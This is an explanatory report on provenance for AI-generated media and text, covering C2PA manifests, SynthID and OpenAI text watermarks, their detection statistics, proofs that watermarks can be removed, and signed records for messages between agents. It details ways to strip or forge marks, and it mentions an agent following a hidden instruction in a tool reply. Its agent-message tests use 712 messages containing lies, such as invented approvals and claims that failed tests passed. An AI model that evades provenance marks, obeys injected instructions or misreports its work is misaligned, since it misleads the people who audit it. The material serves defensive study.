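Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so it has an interest in the standard's success, but Young and colleagues are frank about its limits. They compare manifests with two methods that can still work if the manifest is lost. A watermark is a signal hidden in the picture or sound itself, which can carry a short identifying number. A media fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the picture, without adding anything to the file, and uses to look for a similar code in a database.

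This code should stay the same, or nearly the same, after small changes, unlike a cryptographic hash. In a simple version, the software shrinks the picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares, then writes a 1 for each square brighter than average and a 0 for each darker one. Saving the picture at lower quality will change few of the 64 digits. Repainting "18" as "48" on a small road sign may not change any of them, even though it changes what a driver would do. Two unrelated pictures can also produce the same code, by accident or because an attacker adjusted one of them, so Young and colleagues want a person to review important matches.

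| | Manifest | Watermark | Media fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the information is | Attached to the file | Hidden in the picture or sound | In a database |
| What it provides | Signed history of the file | Usually a short number that leads to a record | A possible match with a stored record |
| After a screenshot | Lost | Often still readable | Often still matches |
| How it can mislead | The signer makes a false statement | A forger copies the mark into another file | Different files produce the same code |

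The three methods can support one another. A company that generates images can store a copy of every manifest on a server, along with the image's watermark number and fingerprint. If a platform strips the manifest from the image, a validator can use the watermark number or the fingerprint to find the copy.

Young and colleagues listed 60 combinations of results that a validator might find when it checks all three, allowing for attacks and technical errors. They rated 20 as high-confidence, meaning that the file is the one that was signed and the statements are unchanged.

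| Manifest in the file | Combinations | High-confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Present, and its hash matches the file | 16 | 16 |
| Present, but its hash does not match | 22 | 2 |
| Absent | 22 | 2 |

In the four cases without a matching manifest in the file, the watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash did match. This works only if a platform removes the manifest but leaves the picture data unchanged. If the platform also compresses the picture, the hash changes, and the recovered manifest provides only low confidence. A fingerprint alone never gives high confidence.

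These figures count kinds of results, not how often each occurs. According to the study, most files will probably have no manifest, watermark or fingerprint match until more companies adopt the standard. The study also assumes that a company generates and signs the media on its own secure servers.

The study's list of 60 combinations isn't meant to be exhaustive, and it omits one kind of conflict. Suppose a forger signs an AI picture with a stolen camera key but fails to remove the watermark. The new manifest matches the file, but the watermark leads to the generator's record. Under the study's proposed procedure, a validator that finds a matching manifest doesn't need to look for a watermark, so it would accept the forgery. Checking both every time would take more work but would expose this forgery.

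Young and colleagues recommend that public validators show only high-confidence results by default, and that companies give investigators access to the weaker signals. They acknowledge the drawback that people may come to distrust genuine pictures without a record, including photographs of atrocities taken by witnesses who had no suitable device.

### Reversal attacks

The study calls an attack a "reversal" if it makes real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. The first kind needs no forgery. Suppose a haulage company wants drivers to ignore a genuine photograph of the new 12-tonne sign. An employee loads it into an AI editor and removes one leaf from a tree. The editor then signs an accurate record that AI modified the picture. If a platform reduces that record to the label "AI", readers may decide that the sign is fake.

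A validator could help by showing a small copy of the original picture with the changed area marked, so that readers could see that the AI edit did not touch the sign. This requires the editor to record the changed area and the platform to keep the full manifest.

In the opposite attack, someone removes the manifest and watermark from an AI picture, then adds a false statement that a camera took it and signs it with a certificate stolen from a device. A validator can reject the picture if the owner has reported the theft and the trust list is up to date. Otherwise, the validator may display the statement as genuine, even if it follows the study's high-confidence rules.

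A third attack changes the date in a photograph's ordinary metadata, which is unsigned. The attack does not affect validators that ignore unsigned metadata, but those that display it can make a photograph of an old disaster look current.

AI detectors, which look for traces of generation in the picture itself, may help when a file has no record. Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's detectors are about 95% accurate on pictures from known generators that haven't been altered to fool them. They cite research in which off-the-shelf detectors scored below 70% on difficult images. Even at 95% accuracy, a detector would wrongly flag many pictures as AI-generated if most of the pictures it checked were genuine. Young and colleagues also point out that a detector's mistakes do more damage when people trust it more.

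### Records made on offline devices

Signed records are easier to secure when a picture is generated on a company's server, because the company controls both the software that writes the record and the key that signs it. The owner of a personal computer can usually alter that software. A security chip can stop the owner from copying the key, but it does much less to stop an altered program from using the key to sign a false record.

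Young and colleagues therefore conclude that a conventional offline camera or recorder cannot provide high-confidence results. Its signature may still prove that nobody has changed the file since it was signed, but not that the picture came through the lens. The researchers want manufacturers to build secure enclaves into devices and protect the connection between the sensor and the enclave. Current phones are closer to this than computers, because Android and iOS can detect when an owner has removed the system's restrictions and can attest that the signing program is unmodified.

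The security levels in C2PA's certificates are meant to show such differences. But when the study appeared, C2PA had no guidance on how validators should present these levels to the public. If one platform hides records with a low level and another shows them without comment, the same photograph will look doubtful on the first and reliable on the second.

Excluding offline devices would also be a poor solution, because people who record abuses often have no internet connection or would be in danger if they used one. Signed records can also put these people at risk. According to World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, C2PA acknowledges in its own documents that its system could cause people to lose control of their personal information and help others suppress speech.

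### Legal duties in the EU and California

Young and colleagues summarized the main marking laws in January 2026. Legislators have since changed parts of the rules, so companies should check the current texts for their deadlines.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, as far as is technically feasible, so that others can detect that AI made or altered them. As of January, the requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A code of practice describing one way to comply was still being prepared.

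California's AI Transparency Act spreads its duties over several groups:

| Start date as of January 2026 | Who must act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Providers of generative AI | Offer a visible label, add a hidden one with details such as the provider's name, and supply a public detection tool |
| January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect and display standard provenance data, and keep it where technically feasible |
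| January 2027 | Sites that host generative AI systems | Not knowingly offer systems that leave out the required labels |
| January 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Give users the option to add provenance data |

On that timetable, an image generator would have to mark the picture of the bridge in December 2026, but a platform could still remove the mark until January 2027.

California requires labels that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. Young and colleagues object that no current method meets this standard, since novices can remove visible labels and skilled attackers can remove hidden ones. They also worry about requiring platforms to display provenance data that follows any widely adopted specification. Ordinary photo metadata could qualify, so a platform might have to show readers a date or location that anyone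 could have typed in.

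## SynthID: hidden marks in AI-generated media and text

A watermark can survive a screenshot or copy-and-paste because it is part of the picture, sound or wording. Google DeepMind introduced its SynthID watermark for images in 2023 and later extended it to text, audio and video. The watermark carries much less information than a C2PA record, and usually shows only that a particular company's AI helped make the output.

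### How a secret key marks a text

SynthID marks a text through the model's choice of words, so anyone who copies the text also copies the mark. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) call the method tournament sampling in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*.

Before the model writes each token, the software hashes the previous four tokens together with a secret key. The result determines a score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary. In the simplest version, the software then draws two candidates from the model's usual probabilities and writes the one with the higher score, choosing at random if the scores are equal. Anyone who has the key can later recompute the scores from the text, without running the model, and average them. Marked text should have a higher average than other text.

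A longer tournament has several rounds, each with its own scores. For three rounds, the software draws eight candidates and pairs them off, which leaves four for the second round and two for the third. Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds, which would take more than a billion draws for each token. The software can avoid this by calculating how each round changes the probabilities. If token *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and score *g*ᵢ, one round changes the probability to

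*p*ᵢ′ = *p*ᵢ × (1 + *g*ᵢ − Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*g*ⱼ)

Suppose the model gives "18" a probability of 73% and "12" a probability of 27%. If the key scores "18" as 1 and "12" as 0, the probability of "18" rises to 93%. If the scores are reversed, it falls to 53%, and if they are equal, it stays at 73%. The average over all possible keys is 73%, so the mark doesn't make a wrong weight limit more likely overall. A stronger version uses more than two candidates in each match. Its marks are easier to detect, but it changes the average probabilities and reduces the quality of the text somewhat.

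With a fixed key, SynthID always favours the same candidates for the next token when the previous four tokens are the same. An auditor who asks a marked service one question a hundred times might therefore get "18" in 93 answers, compared with 73 from an unmarked copy of the same model. Model equality testing could then wrongly conclude that an honest host is serving a different model.

### Short and predictable texts

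In unmarked text, the scores behave like coin tosses and average about 0.5. In marked text with one round, two different candidates both score 0 only a quarter of the time, so the winner scores 1 with probability 0.75. Over 200 tokens, unmarked text has about 100 ones, with a standard deviation of 7. Marked text has about 150, 7 standard deviations higher, which is almost impossible by chance.

But a model is often nearly certain of its next word, and both draws then produce the same token. The key has no choice to influence, so the score is again a coin toss. The expected share of ones is

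0.5 + 0.25 × (probability that the candidates differ)

If the draws are the same 90% of the time, the share of ones is 0.525, or 105 in 200 tokens. About a quarter of unmarked texts have at least that many. The excess over one half is a tenth of what it was, so the detector needs a hundred times as much text, or 20,000 tokens, for the same level of confidence.

| Chance that both draws are the same | Expected share of ones | Standard deviations above chance, 20 tokens | 200 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
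|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 22.4 |
| 50% | 0.625 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 11.2 |
| 90% | 0.525 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 |

The model's full sentence about the bridge has about 20 tokens. Even if the candidates always differed, about one unmarked text in 50 would score as high by chance. Extra rounds provide more evidence per token, but each one leaves less freedom of choice and adds less evidence than the one before. When only one token is possible, it wins all 30 rounds whatever its scores.

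Watermarking works least well on factual text, which often leaves little choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that names Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the only correct next word is "Mathematica". Computer code and arithmetic have the same problem. The details that readers most need to check, such as a weight limit or a date, are therefore the least likely to carry a mark.

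Editing weakens the mark too. Replacing one token changes its own score and the seeds for the next four. If someone replaces one token in ten at random, 59% of positions keep both their original token and the original four before it. If someone replaces one in four, 24% do.

The haulage firm's agent removes the host's mark as a side effect of rewording the sentence. Its version, "Bridge limit: 18 tonnes", shares no run of five tokens with the host's sentence, so none of the mark remains. The agent's own model may add another mark, but the new text is far too short for anyone to detect it.

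### DeepMind's tests on Gemini

DeepMind first tested whether users would notice the mark. Dathathri and colleagues sent a random share of live requests to a marked version of Google's Gemini chatbot and an equal number to the unmarked version, then analysed about 20 million responses. The marked version had a 0.01% higher share of thumbs-up ratings and a 0.02% lower share of thumbs-down ratings, but neither difference was statistically significant.

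Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, since few users can tell whether a weight limit is right. The researchers also ran a smaller controlled test that others could reproduce, using Gemma 7B, an open model, and published the data. Raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Their ratings showed no significant difference in correctness, relevance, helpfulness, grammar or overall quality. With 30 rounds, marking raised the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or 0.57%.

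Dathathri and colleagues also compared SynthID's detection rate with that of an older method, Gumbel sampling, at a false-positive rate of 1%. SynthID detected more marked texts of the same length, and its advantage was greatest at low temperatures. According to Hindustan Times' *Watermarking AI-generated text is getting easier*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the older method in 2022, while working at OpenAI. His method replaces the random noise in Gumbel-Max sampling with numbers that depend on a secret key.

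All of these results come from SynthID's developer. In an independent test of successive edits, *Vaporizer* (2026) found that SynthID's text mark weakened more slowly than one competing mark and faster than another.

### Text marks in Claude and ChatGPT

Google has marked Gemini's text since 2024. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text to comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic applies the mark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region.

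OpenAI built its own watermarking system, textGrain. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* reports that OpenAI will mark the output of ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, for eligible users in the EU. Customers who use OpenAI's models in their own software can turn the mark on for some models.

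TextGrain also uses a secret key to influence the choice of tokens. ASCII.jp's *AIが書いた文章はバレるのか* (2026) explains that TextGrain divides the possible next tokens into groups and uses the key to decide which group to favour, while keeping the original probabilities on average. Desmarais adds in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.'s New Rules* that developers can set how much of the model's freedom of choice the mark may use.

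OpenAI has published accuracy figures for English text, using a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked passages. Desmarais reports these results:

| Passage | Share detected |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | about 80% |
| 400 tokens, unedited | about 95% |
| 400 tokens in a separate editing test, before changes | 92% |
| The same, with 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 66% |
| The same, with up to 25% of words replaced | 17% |

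The first two results are for psychology questions, whose answers can be worded in many ways. Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there's a catch* notes that detection is much worse for mathematics and recipes. Lupa.cz's *Nevymahatelné nařízení EU* reports that the detector finds only 42% to 69% of marks in other European languages, and that translation reliably removes them.

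Even with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, as in the worked example with 100,000 outputs, only 49% of the flags are right if 1% of the texts are marked. If people have replaced a quarter of the words in the marked texts, the share falls to about 15%, so a teacher who accused a student of cheating because of such a flag would usually be wrong.

Some researchers are more optimistic about short texts. Hindustan Times quotes John Thickstun as saying that, with certain combinations of words, a mark could identify a text as short as a tweet with a false-positive rate of one in 10,000. OpenAI's results don't contradict this, because a tweet that could be worded equally well in many ways can hold more evidence of the mark than a long recipe.

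Few people can test a text for these marks. ASCII.jp reported in late October 2026 that OpenAI offered its detector to researchers and expert organizations that applied, and that Anthropic had given limited access to groups such as researchers and news organizations. Google had no public detector for text. A driver who reads about the bridge on a website therefore can't check whether Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT wrote the text.

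A positive result would also be weak evidence of who wrote the text. If Claude translates a person's article, the translation carries the mark because Claude chose every word of it. If Claude only corrects the spelling, it may change too few words for the mark to be detected. Anthropic states that the mark cannot be used to distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited.

### Pictures, video and sound

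For images, a neural network called the encoder makes small changes to the pixels of a finished picture. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains that this lets one encoder mark pictures from any generator. A second network, the decoder, looks for the mark and reads a short message, the payload, which can distinguish one generator or customer from another.

Google has not released the full design. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) reports that SynthID-O, a variant for partner companies, stores a 136-bit payload in a 512-by-512-pixel image. This is enough for about 17 letters of text, so the payload can identify a record but can't contain an image's history. The decoder may still detect the mark when the payload is too damaged to read.

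Gowal and colleagues describe a trade-off between image quality, robustness and payload size. A larger or more durable message requires bigger changes to the pixels, which viewers may notice. The encoder therefore leaves some images unmarked, including nearly uniform ones and logos with flat colours. A simple drawing of a road sign might also go unmarked.

Google tested SynthID-O, its partner variant, with 30 kinds of everyday change, such as compression, cropping, rotation and colour filters. According to Rijo, the decoder found 99.72% of the marks under the most damaging settings, compared with 83.37% for the next best method, with the false-positive rate set at 0.1%. When several strong changes were combined, it found 98.06% and the strongest rival 55.96%. Google ran these tests on its own product, and they measure ordinary damage, which is usually milder than what a determined attacker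 would do.

The false-positive rate has to be very low because there are so many pictures to check. At a rate of 0.1%, a platform that checked a billion unmarked pictures would wrongly flag a million. To reduce errors, the system can decline to decide in doubtful cases, but this leaves some users without an answer.

Less is public about how SynthID marks video and audio. It marks a video's frames and soundtrack separately, so a detector may find a mark in ten seconds of speech but none in the frames. It marks audio by making inaudible changes to the sound wave. Teknófilo's *Google abre SynthID Detector a todos para identificar imágenes, vídeos y audio* reports that Google designed the audio mark to survive MP3 compression and added noise.

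OpenAI's help page confirms that it also uses SynthID. Supported images from ChatGPT, Codex and its developer service carry both a C2PA record and a SynthID mark, while supported audio carries only the SynthID mark.

### The public detector

Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). An earlier version had been available to journalists, researchers and other testers since 2025. The public version checks for marks from Google, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and Google says that Apple will join soon. Previously, Gemini recognized only Google's marks and OpenAI's website recognized only OpenAI's, according to International Business Times' *Google Launches SynthID Detector Worldwide*.

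Users of Google's SynthID Detector sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account and upload an image, video or sound recording. The detector does not accept text. Mynavi News' *AI生成コンテンツの"透かし"をWebで確認 Google「SynthID Detector」一般公開* (2026) reports that it also shows which segments of a video or recording contain the mark. Search Engine Journal's *Google Opens Its SynthID Watermark Detector To The Public* quotes the site's warning: "This is not a general AI detector."

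Google has reported rapid growth in the amount of marked material:

| Date | Images and videos | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Over 100 billion | 60,000 years |
| October 2026 | Over 180 billion | 240,000 years |

In May 2025, Google counted just over 10 billion pieces of content of all kinds. The later figures imply more than half a billion new images and videos a day between May and October 2026. Nobody outside Google has confirmed these figures, and they do not show how many marks remain readable after people share the files.

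The announcement gives no error rates for the public detector, at least in the Greek version Infocom published. SynthID-O's results are the closest available guide, but the live service may use different thresholds, and people upload files damaged in many different ways. Google advises users to upload the best-quality copy they have and to gather other evidence before reaching a conclusion.

A positive result in Google's example reads "This media was made or edited with Google AI", followed by a warning that someone may have edited the file since. A genuine photograph with one small AI edit would therefore get the same result as a picture made entirely by AI.

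### How attackers remove and forge marks

Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can forge text marks or weaken them by paraphrasing. Having another model rewrite the text replaces most of the words on which the score depends. For pictures, an attacker can use a second AI model to generate a similar image from the original without the hidden pattern. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible, so they try to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as they can.

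Forgery can do more harm to an innocent person or company. An attacker who copies a mark onto a genuine photograph can make it look synthetic, and one who learns to imitate a text mark can make a company's model appear to have written a threat. A digital signature resists forgery because anyone can check it with the public key alone. SynthID's text detector needs the same secret key used to make the mark, so Google couldn't publish the key without letting everyone forge its marks.

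An attacker can also change a marked output without removing its mark. Suppose a 400-token description of the bridge carries a strong mark and someone changes "18 tonnes" to "48 tonnes". If each number is a single token, the change affects at most five of the 400 positions, and the detector will still find the mark. A reader might then blame the model for the false number. A hash or signature would reveal the change. Watermarks provide little evidence of integrity because their designers want them to survive this sort of edit.

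A public detector makes attacks easier, since an attacker can alter a file, check whether the mark is still there, and try again. Wprost's *Sprawdzisz, czy zdjęcie stworzyła AI. Google udostępnia wszystkim SynthID Detector* reports that Google allows each user about ten checks a day to hinder this. The detector also returns only a simple verdict, whereas a precise score would show an attacker whether each change had helped. These measures slow attackers but also restrict newsrooms with hundreds of files to check. For larger volumes, Google and partners such as Shutterstock, Snap and Canva are testing a service that software can call directly, according to InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* (2026).

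### Watermarks in the Sand

Better engineering may not solve the problem of removal. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark "strong" if no attacker with limited computing power can erase it without making the output significantly worse. A "weak" watermark survives only a specified set of changes, such as copying or light editing. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

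- The attacker can judge whether a new output answers the original prompt as well as the marked one does.
- The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and enough of these changes can lead from the marked output to almost any other good answer.

The proof assumes that the detector rarely flags unmarked work, so it can count only a small share of all possible good answers as marked. The attacker makes a series of random changes and keeps only those that don't lower the quality. After enough changes, the result is effectively a random good answer, which is very unlikely to be marked. The attacker doesn't need the secret key or any knowledge of the watermarking method.

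The final text doesn't have to mean the same as the original. A different essay that earns the same grade is just as useful to a student who wants to cheat. Keeping every fact about the bridge is harder, because the quality check must catch a change from "18" to "16", and a small model might not have learned the right number.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues tried the attack on three text watermarks that predate SynthID-Text, using the open model Llama 2 7B. Before the attack, the average detection scores were between 3.5 and 8.2 standard deviations above the level for unmarked text. Afterwards they were between 0.7 and 1.6, too low to count as detections even at a false-positive rate of 5%. Comparisons using GPT-4 favored the original texts by an average of less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, but this average includes only the texts from which the attack had removed the mark.

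The theorem applies to any watermark for which its assumptions hold, so its scope depends on how often they do. The researchers argue that a model able to write a good answer can usually recognize one, and that attackers will find both assumptions easier to meet as models improve. The assumptions can fail, for example when a mathematical problem has a single correct answer in a fixed format, because an attacker has no other good answers to move to. But a model has no way to watermark such an answer either.

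The researchers write that even weak watermarks can help developers keep AI-generated text out of training data and can make cheating or misinformation harder. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* considers it realistic to make evasion harder, so that people can identify most AI-generated content, but expects watermarks to be of limited use when the stakes are high. According to Lupa.cz, text watermarks can help measure how much AI text is online and trace campaigns that publish thousands of unedited copies, but they are not useful for judging a single document.

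This defence is reasonable for ordinary reuse, because the employee who puts an AI picture of a bridge on the drivers' website has no reason to attack its watermark.

### When the detector finds nothing

Output without a SynthID mark may still be AI-generated. Many open models don't use SynthID, and International Business Times reports that tools from Meta and Microsoft don't either. The file may also be older than the company's marking system, or come from a product that the system doesn't cover. According to OpenAI, compression, cropping and editing can damage a mark, and an audio clip may be too short for detection. A few predictable sentences of text may contain too little evidence of a mark to detect, even before any editing.

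Suppose 300 of 1,000 pictures came from AI, and the detector finds a mark in half of those and in none of the genuine ones. Of the 850 pictures without a detected mark, 150 still came from AI. A negative result therefore lowers the chance that a picture is synthetic only from 30% to about 18%. Even this reduction assumes that the people who made the pictures did not try to avoid detection. A forger can choose a generator that adds no mark, and the detector will then return the same result as for a genuine photograph.

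## Signed agent messages: recording who produced what

A watermark shows at most which company's AI produced an output. Companies whose agents work together can keep a fuller record by signing the messages their agents send. Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a parcel never arrived. The shop's agent, A, asks a payment company's agent, B, whether to refund the $120. B looks up the parcel in the courier's tracking tool, then replies, "Refund $120." A month later, the shop learns that the parcel had arrived and wants to know who made the mistake.

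### What A2A and MCP leave out

A sends its request over Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents. B queries the courier through Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, describes four kinds of A2A object. An Agent Card states what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. A task is a unit of work, messages carry the conversation about it, and an artifact is the result, in this case B's decision.

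According to Tyk's *A2A security*, A2A credentials travel in the headers of the web request, outside the message. A saved copy of the message alone therefore contains no proof of who sent it.

MCP supports OAuth, a common system for granting access to online services, but leaves it optional. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic that found no authentication on any of about 2,000 MCP servers. Operators may have added it since then. Even with OAuth, the courier learns only that B may use the tool, because the access token doesn't record that B was acting on a request from A.

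A2A also lets a company sign its Agent Card. Software first puts the card into a standard order and spacing, so that the same content always produces the same hash, and then signs it. *Card Signing*, a guide for the agent-building framework AG2, explains that an attacker who replaced B's card could direct A's requests to another server or remove the login requirement. In AG2, signing a card and checking the signature are separate options, so a signature doesn't protect a customer whose software never checks it. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* adds that each operator must decide which signing keys to trust.

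A valid card shows that the holder of a trusted key published B's address and abilities. It doesn't show that B has those abilities. It also doesn't cover the messages B sends later, so the shop can't use it to prove that B approved the refund.

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) adds a signed chain of permissions. The shop could authorise refunds of up to $200, and each agent that passes the task on could lower that limit but not raise it. The last agent can add a signed hash of its result, but this step is optional, so the chain may show who had permission to decide but not what they decided.

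### Receipts that both companies sign

In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu (2026) keep the signing key away from the agent. The company that hosts the agent runs separate software that hashes each output on release and signs a record. The record includes the company's name, the output's hash, an expiry time, the number of earlier steps and a nonce (a random number meant to be used only once).

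In the refund example, the process would be:

1. The shop's software signs a record of A's request.
2. B writes "Refund $120." The payment company's software prepares a record with the hash of this answer and links it to the shop's record.
3. The shop's software signs the link to confirm that it authorised this delegation.
4. The payment company signs the same link, then signs the finished record.

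The text that both companies sign for the link is

link = (purpose label, SHA-256(A's record), B's record)

Here B's record is complete except for the signatures, which come later. The purpose label stops anyone from reusing the signatures in a different protocol.

Liu and Yu also tested a simpler design in which only B's company signs its record, which contains the hash of A's record. A thief with B's key could then write a false answer and attach it to any of the shop's requests whose record the thief had seen. With two signatures, the thief would also need the shop's key, but the shop's software must be online when B answers, and the delegation fails if the software refuses or doesn't respond.

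| Attack | How a verifier detects it | What the verifier can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Changing "$120" to "$720" | The text no longer matches the signed hash | A wrong amount in B's original answer |
| Removing an earlier step | The link to the previous record breaks, or the number of steps is wrong | A step that nobody recorded |
| Replaying an old record | The nonce has appeared before, or the record has expired | The same record sent to another verifier before it expires |
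| Attaching a false answer to A's request | The shop's signature is missing | A forgery by someone with both keys |

Verification can also miss a later step. Suppose B passed the decision to another agent, C, and someone showed an auditor only the records for A and B. Those records would still pass verification, because neither shows how many steps followed it. The auditor would have to learn about C from another source.

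A valid receipt proves that the payment company vouched for the words "Refund $120" in answer to the shop's request. The receipt would look the same if the courier's tool had wrongly reported the parcel lost, or if its reply had contained a hidden instruction that B followed. In Liu and Yu's test with a tool, only the two companies with agents signed. The shop therefore could not tell from such a receipt whether the mistake was B's or the courier's.

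The receipt also does not identify the model. The payment company's software would sign text the same way whether it came from the advertised model, a cheaper one or an employee. To rule out a substitution, the shop would need something like the replays, proofs or enclaves described earlier.

### Tests and costs

Liu and Yu tested their verifiers on 27,000 altered sets of records, such as chains with a step removed or a step from another chain inserted. The verifiers rejected all of them. This is good evidence that the code follows its rules, but Liu and Yu chose the alterations themselves, and they say the result does not measure the strength of the cryptography.

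Signing a record took an average of 0.171 ms in 1,000 runs of a three-agent workflow. The agents returned fixed texts without using a language model. The test used the simpler design, so it did not include the wait for a second company's signature.

A more realistic test connected two agents by A2A, gave one of them an MCP tool and used a local Llama 3.1 model to write the answer. Liu and Yu ran 30 tasks with each design, with all the services on one machine:

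| Design | Average time per task | Size of the evidence | False link made with B's stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|
| No records | 770.8 ms | None | Nobody can check it |
| One signature per link | 826.2 ms | 1,868 bytes | Accepted |
| Two signatures per link | 813.1 ms | 2,096 bytes | Rejected |

The design with two signatures added 42.3 ms, or 5.5%. The simpler design appeared to add more, although it does less work, so the difference is probably noise. When timed separately in the two-signature design, issuing the record took 11.6 ms and checking it took 16.7 ms, while the model took 681.3 ms to write its answer.

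The team also ran the design on three Amazon servers in separate data-centre zones. This test used no model or encrypted connections, and issuing a record took 3.7 ms and checking it took 5.0 ms. Neither test involved independent companies.

### Evidence for the claims in a message

Suppose A's request also includes the claim "Alice approved refunds up to $200 for this order." The shop's signature proves that the shop sent this claim, but A may have made it up. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes Proof-Carrying Messages, which attach evidence to such claims.

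Each of A's tool calls goes to a signer, a service that A cannot control, which adds a record to a Merkle log. When A makes a claim, it attaches the relevant records and proof that they are in the log. B's software then marks the claim as proven, unproven or failed. If the only evidence is A's own report of what it did, the claim stays unproven.

Connecting signed records to claims is harder than signing the records. An agent can choose the labels of its own calls, so it could ask Alice to approve reading a file, label that call "refund-81-approved", and later cite her approval as permission for a refund. An early draft of the protocol accepted this. The current version requires the record of Alice's answer, the question she was asked, and the call the question was about.

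The protocol covers only four kinds of claim: that a test command succeeded, a person approved a call, the agent reached a website, or the agent wrote a file. B could therefore prove that it contacted the courier's server, but not that the courier reported the parcel lost.

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, of which 712 contained lies such as invented approvals, edited records and claims that failed tests had passed. He compared it with models of what other protocols let a receiver check:

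| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Plain A2A | 712 |
| A2A with a signed Agent Card | 712 |
| Signed web requests, with a check for replays | 682 |
| Receipts from a public log (SCITT) | 550 |
| Signed payment permissions (AP2) | 504 |
| Signed requests, SCITT and AP2 together | 365 |
| Proof-Carrying Messages | 10 |

The signed Agent Card caught none of the lies because the liar was the card's genuine owner. Proof-Carrying Messages rejected 626 lies and marked another 76 as unproven, which stops those 76 only if receivers don't act on unproven claims. The ten accepted lies all relied on old evidence. In five of them, a test had passed but then failed after someone changed the code, and the sender cited only the pass. A receiver can reduce this risk by refusing old records.

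The comparison favours Ghosh's protocol because he chose the lies and modelled rival protocols from their specifications without running their software. Plain A2A was never designed to check whether tests had passed. In the first run, Ghosh's protocol accepted 23 of 687 lies, including some that used approval for a $5 refund to support a request for $50. He fixed several faults and retested on largely the same messages, so the error rate may be higher than the final 1.4% for lies he didn't anticipate.

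Of 83 honest messages, the verifier accepted 69, marked 12 as unproven and rejected two. Both rejected messages contained a correct claim that the agent had reached a website, but the website had returned a "page not found" error, which the system recorded as a failed call. A message with one claim was typically 4 to 6 kB and took about a millisecond to check. The sender also had to wait about a second for the log to publish a root that covered the new records.

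### Logs with independent witnesses

Receivers of Proof-Carrying Messages must trust whoever runs the signer and its log. Suppose the payment company runs them and keeps two versions of the log. It shows the shop a version in which record 6 is "refund approved" and shows an auditor a version in which record 6 is "refund refused". Each version has its own Merkle root, and all the proofs within it are valid. The shop and the auditor would discover the difference only if they compared roots.

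An independent witness can do this for them. The witness stores the roots it has signed. When the log grows from 8 records to 12, the payment company sends the new root with a few hashes that prove the first 8 records haven't changed. The witness signs the new root only if this proof is valid. An honest witness will therefore sign only one of the two versions, and a reader who requires its signature will reject the other.

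Readers can require signatures from several witnesses in case one is dishonest. If they require *k* signatures from *n* witnesses, any two groups of *k* have at least

2*k* − *n*

members in common. With four signatures required from five witnesses, at least three witnesses would have to sign both versions for the payment company to deceive two readers.

Witnesses will sign a log with false or missing records as long as the payment company shows everyone the same log. Ghosh's protocol makes witnesses optional and uses them only for the log's roots. Someone who steals the signer's key could therefore forge messages and permissions even if the witnesses refused to sign a false log.

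Liu and Yu's design has no public log, but its second signature offers some of the protection a log would. The payment company can't link a different answer to the shop's request unless the shop signs again. The two companies could still agree to show an auditor a false version.

### Checking a whole case

The messages in a case can all be authentic and still not support the final decision. For example, an agent might have relied on a genuine tracking result for the wrong parcel. *A2A-CaseVerify* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) checks a complete file of saved messages and events against a list of what it should contain.

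Their example is an insurance claim. A doctor opens a case, one agent orders a laboratory test, a second reports the result, and a third submits the claim. The verifier requires all four events to be present, linked, in the correct order and part of the same case. For a refund, it could similarly require the customer's complaint, the tracking result for that order and the decision.

When the companies save the file, software builds a Merkle tree from its events and links. An auditor can later recompute the tree's root without contacting any of the companies. The auditor's software also checks the file against the list, so it can reject a file that lacks a laboratory result even if every hash is correct. In the tests, it accepted the valid file and rejected 13 altered ones. It also accepted a separate file made with A2A's official Python software. All the evidence was synthetic, and the tests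 covered only the list for insurance claims.

The auditor must obtain the original root from a trusted source, such as a witnessed log. The root doesn't cover the list of requirements, so two auditors with different lists could reach opposite conclusions about the same file. A2A-CaseVerify doesn't authenticate the agents' identities or the origin of their messages, though signed receipts could provide evidence of both. A complete file also doesn't show that the laboratory result was correct.

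### Prototypes and working systems

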